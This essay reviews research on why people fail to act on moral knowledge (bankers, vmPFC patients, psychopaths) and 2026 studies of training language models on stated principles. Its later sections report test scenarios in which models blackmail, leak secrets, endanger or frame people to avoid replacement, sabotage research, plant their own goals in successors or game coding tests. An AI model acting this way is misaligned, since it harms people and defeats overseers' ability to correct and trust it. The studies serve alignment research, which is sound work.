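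Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, disputed this interpretation, arguing that the bankers might have been following the requirements of their profession rather than a dishonest culture. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal also found that bank employees took less risk in an investment task with real money when they had their profession in mind, so the reminder did not simply make them more reckless. A University of Zurich summary cautions against concluding that the banking industry as a whole has a dishonest culture. It also mentions proposals that bankers swear an oath like the one doctors take, but notes that nobody had yet tested whether this would work.

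### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the coin task with bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East, and with people in other jobs. The table gives the share of tosses each group reported as wins.

| Group | People | Without questions about work | After questions about work |
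|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, bank employees | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Original study, other employees | 133 | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Asia-Pacific bankers | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Middle Eastern bankers | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Asia-Pacific employees outside banking | 242 | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Middle Eastern financial regulators | 67 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| European financial regulators | 205 | 52.6% | 52.2% |

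Questions about work made no statistically significant difference to cheating in any of the new groups. The new bankers cheated a little, but about as much whether or not they had been thinking about their jobs. Thinking about their jobs did not make them more materialistic either. The table also gives some reason to doubt that bankers are unusually dishonest, because the people who cheated most in the original study were employees from other industries who had not been thinking about work.

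The new results do not prove that the original finding was a fluke. The increase was 6.6 percentage points in the original bank and 1.0 in the much larger Asia-Pacific sample, but the original estimate is so imprecise that chance could explain the gap. A weighted average of the three groups of bankers gives an increase of about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. If thinking about the job makes bankers in general less honest, the effect is probably much smaller than the original study suggested.

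It may also differ between banks. Rahwan and colleagues describe the bank in the original study as an investment bank, while both of theirs were commercial. They approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only these two agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Rahwan and colleagues think that only banks with a sound culture would have volunteered. If so, we can learn little from their results about the banks that refused.

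The reminder may not have worked equally well everywhere, either. To check whether the questions had made people think about banking, Rahwan and colleagues asked them to complete fragments of words. In the Asia-Pacific sample, people who had answered questions about work formed more banking words than the others. In the Middle East they did not, but the test may have been flawed, because many people there completed "_ _ oker" as "cooker", a common local word for a stove, instead of "broker".

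Even within one profession, the effect can vary by region. Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024) studied truth-telling and identity among scientists around the world and found an effect in North America that was reversed in Southern Europe and East Asia.

### Telling the three explanations apart

Of these experiments, only the one with seminary students varied both the reminder and the pressure, so it could in principle separate all three explanations. A student who had never held the ideal of helping strangers, or who lacked moral motivation altogether, should walk past the man whether or not she is late and whatever she has just read. A student who holds the ideal but isn't thinking of it should be more likely to stop after reading the parable. A student who holds the ideal but cares more about being on time should stop when she has time to spare.

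Darley and Batson had too few students to use the design this way. They did show that a lack of the ideal is unlikely to explain the difference between the late students and the rest, because the assistant's instructions were assigned at random. But hurry can keep people from noticing a need or give them a reason to ignore it, and only the interviews help to tell which happened. The study also can't show whether seminary students helped more than other people would have, because only seminary students took part.

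The experiment with the oath is better evidence that people can hold an ideal without having it fully in mind. A survey question is unlikely to create a concern for patients in a few seconds, so it probably brought out one that the students already had. It may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. The experiment cannot show how easily money outweighs that concern, because generosity cost the student the same amount per unit in all four games where the student paid. The bank experiments are also a reason for caution, because the original one was about the same size and used a similar reminder, and its effect mostly disappeared in larger samples.

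Another explanation, from the original bank study, is that a reminder can bring a competing norm to mind. The bank employees could win the same amount whichever questions they answered, so a larger temptation cannot explain the extra wins. If the effect was real, thinking about work may have made them care more about money or less about honesty. The coin task cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also cannot identify the people who would have cheated anyway, because it measures dishonesty only at the group level.

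Experimenters could use Darley and Batson's design far more thoroughly on a language model than on people, running the same situation thousands of times, with and without a reminder of the relevant principle and with more or less pressure to finish a task. If the model behaved badly only under pressure, they would know that it could follow the principle but that the pressure stopped it. The effect of a reminder would be harder to interpret than it is in people. Reading the oath probably does not give a medical student new values in a few seconds, but a principle in a model's prompt can work as an instruction. A model that behaves well after such a reminder may be acting on a value it already had, or it may just be following the prompt.

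## People who know moral rules but do not follow them

The seminary students who passed the man in the alley were in a hurry. Some people with brain damage behave badly for years without that pressure, even though they can explain what a decent person would do. They are a good test of whether understanding a norm is enough to make someone follow it. The argument from human ideals depends on the assumption that a concept can become a motive once people understand it. If this requires a particular part of the brain, developers need to know whether a language model has anything equivalent.

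### Brain damage in adults

This damage is to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the brain's frontal lobes, just above the eyes. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, describe a man known as EVR, who was happily married with two children and a leader in his community. After surgeons removed a large tumor from this area, his personality changed and he lost his respect for social conventions. Yet when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him on moral dilemmas and social problems in 1991, he did at least as well as healthy people. He still knew what people ought to do but no longer seemed to act on that knowledge.

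According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, other adults with this damage also typically do well on standard tests of language, memory and intelligence. But they become self-centered, make poor decisions and feel little emotion, apart from outbursts of frustration.

Neurologists at the University of Iowa have used a card game to find out what these patients lack. The player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a fine. Over ten cards, the fines add up to $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so the net results are:

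- A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players learn to prefer C and D. Skin electrodes show that they also begin to sweat slightly when they consider taking a card from a bad deck. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing A and B and don't sweat beforehand, although their skin reacts normally to a sudden loud noise. The Iowa researchers suggest that experience normally attaches feelings to our options, and that these feelings guide our choices before we have reasoned anything out. Without these feelings, a patient can know that a choice is bad and make it anyway.

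The card game affects only the player's own money, so it can't show whether patients care less about other people. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues tested this in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), with 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each turn, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. The credits went to the participant on half the turns and to an anonymous stranger on the other half.

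The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but for the stranger they earned about 27% fewer credits than healthy people and 24% fewer than patients with damage elsewhere. The damage seems to weaken the motivation to help other people in particular, but it doesn't remove it. Averaged over both kinds of turn, the vmPFC patients agreed to squeeze for 81% of the easiest offers and 63% of the hardest, so they must often have worked for the stranger too. Damage to one outer part of the region was associated with more willingness to help, so researchers who treat the vmPFC as a single unit may be averaging over parts that do different things.

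Two other experiments give conflicting evidence about how much these patients care. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, by Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), participants overheard someone describe a personal tragedy before playing a bargaining game. People without vmPFC damage gave more money to a partner they believed was suffering, but the patients did not. Scheffer and colleagues repeatedly let 13 vmPFC patients choose between describing a photograph of a refugee child and focusing on what the child was feeling. The patients chose to focus on the child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other damage and 37% for healthy people. The patients evidently don't avoid thinking about other people's suffering, but thinking about a child in a photograph requires no sacrifice and helps nobody, so this is weak evidence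 of what they would do for a real child.

### Brain damage in early childhood

EVR had learned the rules of adult life long before his operation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at Iowa described two young adults who had suffered brain injuries before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one of them, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but at three she hardly responded to scolding or physical punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and ran away from home. She later had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe when surgeons removed a tumor when he was three months old. He ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts, sometimes assaulted people and neglected a child he had fathered, and like the woman he showed no guilt.

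Both had normal intelligence. They had grown up in stable homes with college-educated parents who devoted a lot of time to them, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally.

Unlike EVR, these two did badly on tests of moral reasoning. The researchers told them about a man who can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug, and asked what he should do and why. Both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They could think of few ways to settle a quarrel over which television channel to watch. They also did badly at the card game, as adult patients do.

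Anderson and colleagues suggest that the damaged region normally helps children learn from reward and punishment, and that these two patients may never have acquired the social knowledge that depends on such learning. If so, it was not enough that parents, teachers and the staff of treatment programs had explained the rules to them for years. This is a problem for any theory that children pick up values mainly by absorbing what people say.

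Two patients can't establish much, though, and they may have known more than their scores suggest. Someone who mentions only punishment when asked about theft may still know that other people think theft is wrong. Both patients made childish attempts to cover up what they had done, so they must have known that somebody would object.

The team had also studied more than 25 people who were injured as adults. These patients generally did not steal or attack anyone, and the harm they did was mostly to themselves. A normal childhood therefore seems to give some lasting protection. This protection could come from knowing the rules, or from decades of practice at following them, which may survive as habit.

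Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied a larger group. Ulu (2014) reports in *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* that they compared eight people whose vmPFC was damaged by age 16 with nine who had early damage elsewhere, six whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood, and 12 healthy people. Participants read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Some acts served only the participant's own interests, such as harming an annoying boss. Others helped people and had little downside, such as lying to protect someone from injury. In the hardest scenarios, the participant could save a group of people only by doing something terrible, such as smothering a crying baby.

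People with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) agreed to the self-serving acts more often than any other group. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm the boss. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that patients injured before the age of five agreed most often, while those injured as adults rarely agreed, much like healthy people. The group was small, so the trend with age is uncertain. The patients with early damage were as willing as anyone to lie to protect others. The researchers take this as a sign that these patients value other people's welfare but give it too little weight when it conflicts with their own.

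These questions are about what a person would do, not what is right. A patient who says he would harm his boss may still know that it is wrong. The results therefore support the idea that early damage weakens moral motivation, but they don't confirm that it also impairs moral knowledge. The evidence for impaired knowledge comes mainly from Anderson's two patients and a few similar cases.

People injured as adults don't make entirely normal moral judgments either. The six in this comparison came from an earlier study by Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), and they were unusually willing to smother the baby. Perhaps most people refuse partly because imagining the act horrifies them.

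### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. Psychopaths usually have no visible brain injury, but they often behave much like Anderson's patients. Researchers once had good reason to think that psychopaths don't really understand morality. Most people distinguish breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to a restaurant, from moral wrongs, such as hitting the waiter, but in several studies adult psychopaths tended to judge both equally forbidden.

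*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. The men read 21 dilemmas in which they could harm one person for some benefit, usually saving others. In seven the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was more personal, as when someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to cause the indirect harms, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind.

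A standard stress test, in which people perform in front of judges, raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because the dilemmas did not measure how much anyone cared. The first half rests on a sample of only 14 psychopaths, which could easily miss a real difference. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm benefited others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to act. Offenders in a psychiatric center also have an obvious reason to give acceptable answers. The researchers tried to guard against lying by asking direct questions, such as how important it is to keep a promise, but a liar would find it even easier to give acceptable answers to those.

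Only three of the dilemmas benefited the man himself, and psychopaths may differ most on dilemmas of this kind. Ulu reports that Taber-Thomas and colleagues re-analyzed another study of prisoners and found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to endorse self-serving acts, as were people with early brain damage.

The wording of the question may also matter. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students ten dilemmas. In one, poisonous fumes are about to reach 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert them to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy were more likely to say they would act, but no more likely to call the action acceptable.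 For every ten extra points on the questionnaire's measure of these traits, the odds of saying they would act rose by about half. This matches the idea that psychopathy affects what people are prepared to do more than what they think is right. But these were ordinary students, 91 of them women, and diverting the fumes would save a net 52 lives, so being willing to divert them is hardly a sign of bad character.

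Tassy and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier studies conflict. They say psychopaths answered normally when researchers asked whether an act was moral, and cite Cima's study as the example. But according to that study's methods section, the researchers asked "Would you X?", so the wording can't explain why they found no difference.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) write that research on explicit moral judgment has found no consistent deficit in psychopaths. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a later meta-analysis that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, which discusses a study of about 250 prisoners, calls the evidence quite mixed. Studies may disagree partly because some questions measure people's own standards and others measure what they think society's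 standards are. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ a little from other people on both questions. These differences in judgment look small compared with the differences in how psychopaths behave.

### Whether a moral judgment has to motivate

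Philosophers have long argued about whether someone can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Internalists think this is impossible because making a moral judgment partly consists in being motivated to follow it, although a stronger motive can outweigh that one. Externalists think it is possible because the motivation comes from something separate from the judgment, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

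When someone describes a thief who calls theft wrong but steals without a qualm, internalists standardly reply that he is only reporting what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can say which foods are sinful. This reply is hard to refute with an imaginary thief, because the philosopher who invents him can also decide whether he really thinks theft is wrong.

Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like EVR are counterexamples to internalism. They learned moral words in the ordinary way and used them sincerely for decades. After the injury, they still apply them to much the same cases and give similar reasons. It would be arbitrary to say that they stopped making moral judgments on the day of the operation. Yet their conduct and missing skin responses suggest that these judgments no longer motivate them. An internalist could instead claim only that moral judgments motivate people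 who are rational or psychologically normal. Roskies thought this made the view too weak to be interesting, since an externalist can agree that most people are motivated to do what they think is right.

Critics have questioned whether the patients are as clear a case as she needs. In laboratory tests, patients judge what imaginary people should do, so a patient who says that a man in a story should keep his promise might never think "I ought to keep mine" when the moment comes. A missing skin response is also only an indirect sign of missing motivation. Lockwood and colleagues' patients still worked for a stranger fairly often, which adds to the doubt. An internalist who claims only that moral judgments always motivate a little could accept everything researchers have found.

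That small remaining motive matters less for the argument about language models than it does to philosophers. A developer who wants an honest model needs one that acts honestly when lying would be advantageous, and a motive too weak to affect its behavior is of little use. The patients show that a person's moral motivation can become much weaker while their ability to reason about morality stays nearly the same. This counts against the simple view that understanding supplies the motive, but not against Wheaton's argument, which relies on training to supply it.

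### How Millidge thinks concepts become motives

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that human values are mainly linguistic concepts. He describes roughly the following process:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns to predict what a person will see and hear, including what other people will say. Concepts such as fairness form along the way because they are useful for prediction.
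2. People talk about right and wrong all the time, and parents teach it deliberately. A child therefore learns to predict which acts others will call good.
3. The brain's reward system receives signals from the cortex, so it can learn to treat a concept as rewarding. Praise for acting on the concept helps, and so do its associations. Someone who already likes one political cause, and keeps hearing about a second alongside it, will tend to like the second as well.
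4. The concept can now guide plans, because the person can ask what they should do and act on the answer. It also serves as a source of reward that trains new habits of thought.

On Millidge's account, values are only loosely tied to drives. A starving person thinks about food, but once people are fed and safe, ideas from their culture guide most of what they do. He uses this to explain why people are so inconsistent, since a drive can overpower a value and a habit of thought can outlast the belief that produced it. He admits that the theory is highly speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

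### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes thinks this leaves out the most important ingredient. He sets out his own account in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. It starts from the rewards that people are born with, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He proposes that one of these is Approval Reward, and that it works like this:

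1. When two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased, the other feels good. If she seems unhappy, the other feels bad.
2. The reaction spreads to similar situations, including those in which she is absent and the other person merely imagines what she would think.
3. The reward therefore responds to thoughts and plans as well as to events. A man who decides to return a lost wallet feels a little pride at once, because his friends would approve if they knew.
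4. Over time, he comes to want whatever his friends and heroes would admire. This includes having admirable desires, so he may want to stop wanting cigarettes.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward probably affects most people thousands of times a day. He also uses it to explain how people carry out long plans. He thinks someone saving to buy a car in three months starts being rewarded immediately, because they feel proud of being sensible and perhaps tell friends about it.

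Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rules, and to deceive her when that works better than obeying. The button responds only to what the owner sees, whereas Approval Reward also responds to what the person is thinking, so the person can't escape it by acting in secret.

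One reader asked how this could explain why people punish others for breaking norms, since punishing a liar would earn no approval if nobody had ever done it, and so the practice could never start. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for other reasons. For example, two sisters may get angry at each other because one wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they dislike. After that, a woman can impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar. This may be part of what makes three-year-olds scold a puppet that plays a game wrongly. But Byrnes hasn't worked out every step, and the brain cells that are supposed to track who is a friend or an enemy are still hypothetical.

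Another reader described herself as extremely sensitive to what people thought of her, yet almost incapable of guilt. This fits poorly with the theory that guilt and pride come largely from sensitivity to approval. Byrnes suggested that she might feel guilt without recognizing it, since she had trouble identifying her emotions. The reader thought this was partly right, but that she had also suppressed guilt over the years because it was so unpleasant. Either explanation may be right, but a theory that can explain both the presence and the absence of guilt is hard to test.

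A third view is that people have a dedicated norm system like the one Sripada and Stich proposed. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* also describes such a system. If complying with norms is a basic motive, it need not depend on a wish for approval.

### Their disagreement about words

In a comment on Millidge's essay, Byrnes wrote that he saw no reason to give words a special role. A word can have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people also find it hard to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, although he thinks language shapes most of them.

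That removes much of the disagreement. The rest is about where the motive comes from. Byrnes said that wanting to impress one's friends is as basic a reward as eating when hungry, so a well-fed person still has strong drives. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, but pointed out that people win it by living up to whatever their own society admires, so the same drive can produce a monk in one place and a soldier in another. Byrnes also said that he had come to value acting with integrity for itself. He felt some pull towards it even when he was sure that nobody would catch him, though not always enough to act on it.

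### What the patients can tell us about the two accounts

Both accounts can explain EVR. Millidge thinks rewards become attached to concepts partly in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the damaged region. EVR would then have kept his concepts but lost most of the reward attached to them. On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward comes from the hypothalamus, deeper in the brain, but it has to respond to imagined approval. If the vmPFC helps connect imagined approval to the reward, a patient with vmPFC damage should still enjoy praise from someone in the room but feel little pride or shame when alone. Researchers could test this by repeating the handle-squeezing experiment with and without an observer.

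People with early brain damage are harder for Millidge to explain. If children learn moral concepts by predicting what people say, a child with intact language should grow up knowing the rules, even without caring about them. But Anderson's two patients reasoned about morality like children. Millidge does accept that what people want affects what they pay attention to, and therefore what they learn, so a child who doesn't mind being scolded would have little reason to listen to what the scolding is about.

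Byrnes can explain the two patients as children who never learned to care what others think because they had no working Approval Reward. But the girl also ignored physical punishment, and both patients lost money at cards, so they lacked more than a social reward. Brain injuries are too imprecise to show what happens when only Approval Reward is missing. Psychopaths may be a better test. Byrnes suspects that many of them have unusually weak bodily reactions from birth, which is consistent with Cima and colleagues' finding that psychopaths' cortisol levels stayed flat in front of judges.

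### Values that run in families

Psychologists also find that people inherit some of the differences in their values. They usually study this by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genes, is

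h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins. If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability would be 2 × 0.2, or 40%. Real estimates for political and religious attitudes in adults are often between about 30% and 50%. *The Heritability of Human Values*, the 2022 essay that criticizes Turner and Pope, relies on findings of this kind.

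Genes could make people more anxious, more easily disgusted or more eager for approval, and so make some of the ideas they hear more attractive than others. But genes couldn't contain a specific opinion, such as one about income tax, so these figures don't mean that 40% of a conservative's beliefs are in his genes. In religion, for example, which church people belong to depends mostly on how their parents raised them, whereas how devout they are as adults is partly heritable.

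That gives some support to Byrnes, who generally prefers to explain personality differences by the strength of people's inborn drives. Millidge can accept it too, since he allows that drives influence which concepts people find rewarding. But it weakens the comparison between people and language models. Two children who hear the same sermon have different temperaments, and those temperaments developed in a species that had to live in groups. A model's only comparable inheritance is what its developers and training data supply.

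### An AI without social rewards

The two accounts differ more over AI than over people. Millidge expects a model trained on human writing to acquire human-like concepts of value, and larger models to acquire them more accurately. Developers then have to attach the model's motivation to those concepts and make the connection hold under pressure. He is unsure whether current methods do this reliably, but he doesn't think the model needs human social drives. He even sees an advantage in leaving them out, because they often conflict with the values people profess, and an AI could learn to act on those values instead of copying how people behave.

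Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how developers build the AI. He expects the most powerful future systems to learn mainly from reward, through trial and error. Such an agent would have no Approval Reward unless programmers built one in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. It would behave like the robot with the secret button. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep that goal, and it would resist people who tried to change it.

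Language models are different because they learn largely by imitating people, most of whom have Approval Reward. They therefore behave to some extent as if they had it too. Optimists find this encouraging, while pessimists reply that the behavior is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know who is right. He stays out of the debate because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

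Millidge's distinction is less clear in practice, because developers now train language models heavily by reward after the models have learned to imitate. A coding model may begin by imitating a conscientious engineer well and then earn rewards for passing tests, whether or not its code is good. If the imitation is only a starting point, enough of this training could replace it with a desire to pass the tests. If he is right, developers could prevent that by also rewarding the model for acting on its concept of honest work, provided that the reward depends on honesty and not just on looking honest to a grader.

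EVR and the ethics professors who condemned eating meat but still ate it would have impressed anyone who only asked for their views. Experiments on trained models therefore also have to check what a model does when honesty puts it at a disadvantage.

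## Language models trained on stated principles

Someone persuaded by an argument to give up meat can apply the same reasoning to foods the argument didn't cover. If language models acquire values in a similar way, training a model on a named principle should affect its conduct in more situations than training it on examples alone. Several laboratories tested this in 2026, partly because they already give their models written principles. In January, for instance, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the character it wants Claude models to have. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails and left less to judgment.

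### Reading about good and bad AIs

Language models are trained on text about AIs long before they are trained to act as AIs, and many of the AIs in that text lie or rebel. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether this text affects how a model behaves. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the texts differed only in what they included about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for the third model and behaving well for the fourth. These documents included news stories, research papers and film plots.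 They made up about 1% of the text and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative behavior.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents dealt with scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

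| What the model read | Chose the bad action, matched questions | Chose the bad action, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good AIs helped about as much on the unmatched questions as on the matched ones, while documents about bad AIs affected answers only to the matched questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing the subject, perhaps because a model trained on no text about such dilemmas has learned little about how an AI should handle them.

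All four models then went through the same chat training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When an instruction also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose the bad action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about bad AIs also chose the bad action less often than the one that had read ordinary text, which would be surprising if models simply imitated what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to remove. The documents about good AIs did not have to come early to help. A model that read them only at the end of pretraining chose the bad action 15% of the time after chat training, and one that read them throughout did so 13% of the time.

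This experiment shows that a model's idea of how AIs usually behave can affect its own choices, much as people infer what is right from what is usual. It doesn't compare principles with examples, because the documents contained both, showing an AI doing the right thing and giving its reasons. The test was also easy, since a model gives up nothing by picking the better of two written options. Models this small can't do much else.

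In March, researchers at OpenAI tried some of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of the model: one trained on documents about good AIs, one on documents about bad AIs, and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics and coding problems, but no safety training. The documents still affected answers to the two-option questions, though less than in January. In open conversation, and in tasks where the model acted on its own, the good-AI version did not behave consistently better than the bad-AI version. Both did at least as well as the third version on every conversational test. Training on stories about such dilemmas may help a little, however the AI in them behaves. The large effect from January therefore seems to depend on a small model,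 light later training or test questions that resemble the documents.

### The same conduct with and without reasons

To compare principles with examples, Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the examples the same and changed the reasons for them (*Model Spec Midtraining*, May 2026). They wrote two specifications, which are accounts of how a model should behave, with the same preference for cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason was that cream cheese is affordable, and in the other, that it is American. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on many documents about the first specification and another copy on many documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

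The copies generalized differently from those conversations. The first preferred cheaper things in subjects such as art and transport, which the training had not covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents generalized less well. The conversations were consistent with several possible values, and the documents made clear which one the model should learn. Similarly, knowing that her parents want a tidy house would help the girl who spilled juice understand which value to learn.

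The same method worked in a more serious test. The model handles a company's email, learns from the messages that it will soon be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The fine-tuning used only single questions and answers, with no emails or tools. Training on documents about its specification and then on examples reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Training on examples alone, even with written-out reasoning, reduced it only to 48%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the documents and to 14% without them.

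Most of this advantage came when examples were scarce. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that training on the documents first could replace 90% to 98% of them. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did equally well without the documents. So learning the principle first greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but it may not teach a model anything it couldn't learn from enough examples.

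Anthropic reported a similar comparison the same month. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They put it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on new transcripts in which the assistant behaved well and also discussed the ethics of its choice reduced the rate to about 3%.

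The assistant did nothing wrong in either set of transcripts, so the improvement from 15% to 3% must have come from what it said about its choices. The reasons it gave may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers produced the better transcripts by temporarily instructing the assistant to be honest, open and respectful of rules, which could also have changed its tone and thoroughness.

In the researchers' most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a goal more easily, and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and also improved the model's score on a broader check of its behavior. Such conversations evidently don't help much unless the advice is good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote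 each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate of bad conduct rose to 19%.

In a separate experiment, training models on both documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail. The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so some of what they had learned was still knowledge about a character, much as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids without believing it is wrong to eat them.

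Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave reasons for them, and the third added sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions improved the models' conduct and made them less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of reinterpretation was 20% with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. Nachmanides similarly used the purpose of the Sabbath to rule out hauling barrels all day.

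*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), however, found that giving a smaller model reasons for its rules made little difference to its behavior. With or without the reasons, rewards in later training could lead the model to break the rules.

### Principles without examples

If models can learn values as converts do, they should be able to follow a rule they have read about but never seen anyone apply. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world whose rules the models could not already know. In this world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter with seven clauses sets out how it should choose, for example by favoring crews that have had fewer voyages that year. The charter never mentions cost.

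The models read documents about the whole charter and then saw examples that covered five of its seven clauses. Models learned those five perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter, so only the other two clauses show whether reading helped. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed those two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of the documents included worked examples of these two clauses, and when the researchers replaced those with general descriptions, the benefit shrank further. Reading about a rule evidently helps a model follow it, but much less than seeing it applied.

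A second experiment used examples in which the crew that the charter favored was also the cheapest, so the clerk could have been following the charter or saving money. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined which motive the model learned. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter favored. A model trained on this version followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

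A sensible learner might have done the same thing, though it looks like a serious failure. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, and the only examples that distinguished between them all supported saving money. The girl with the juice would change her mind just as quickly if her parents scolded her once for walking past a spill.

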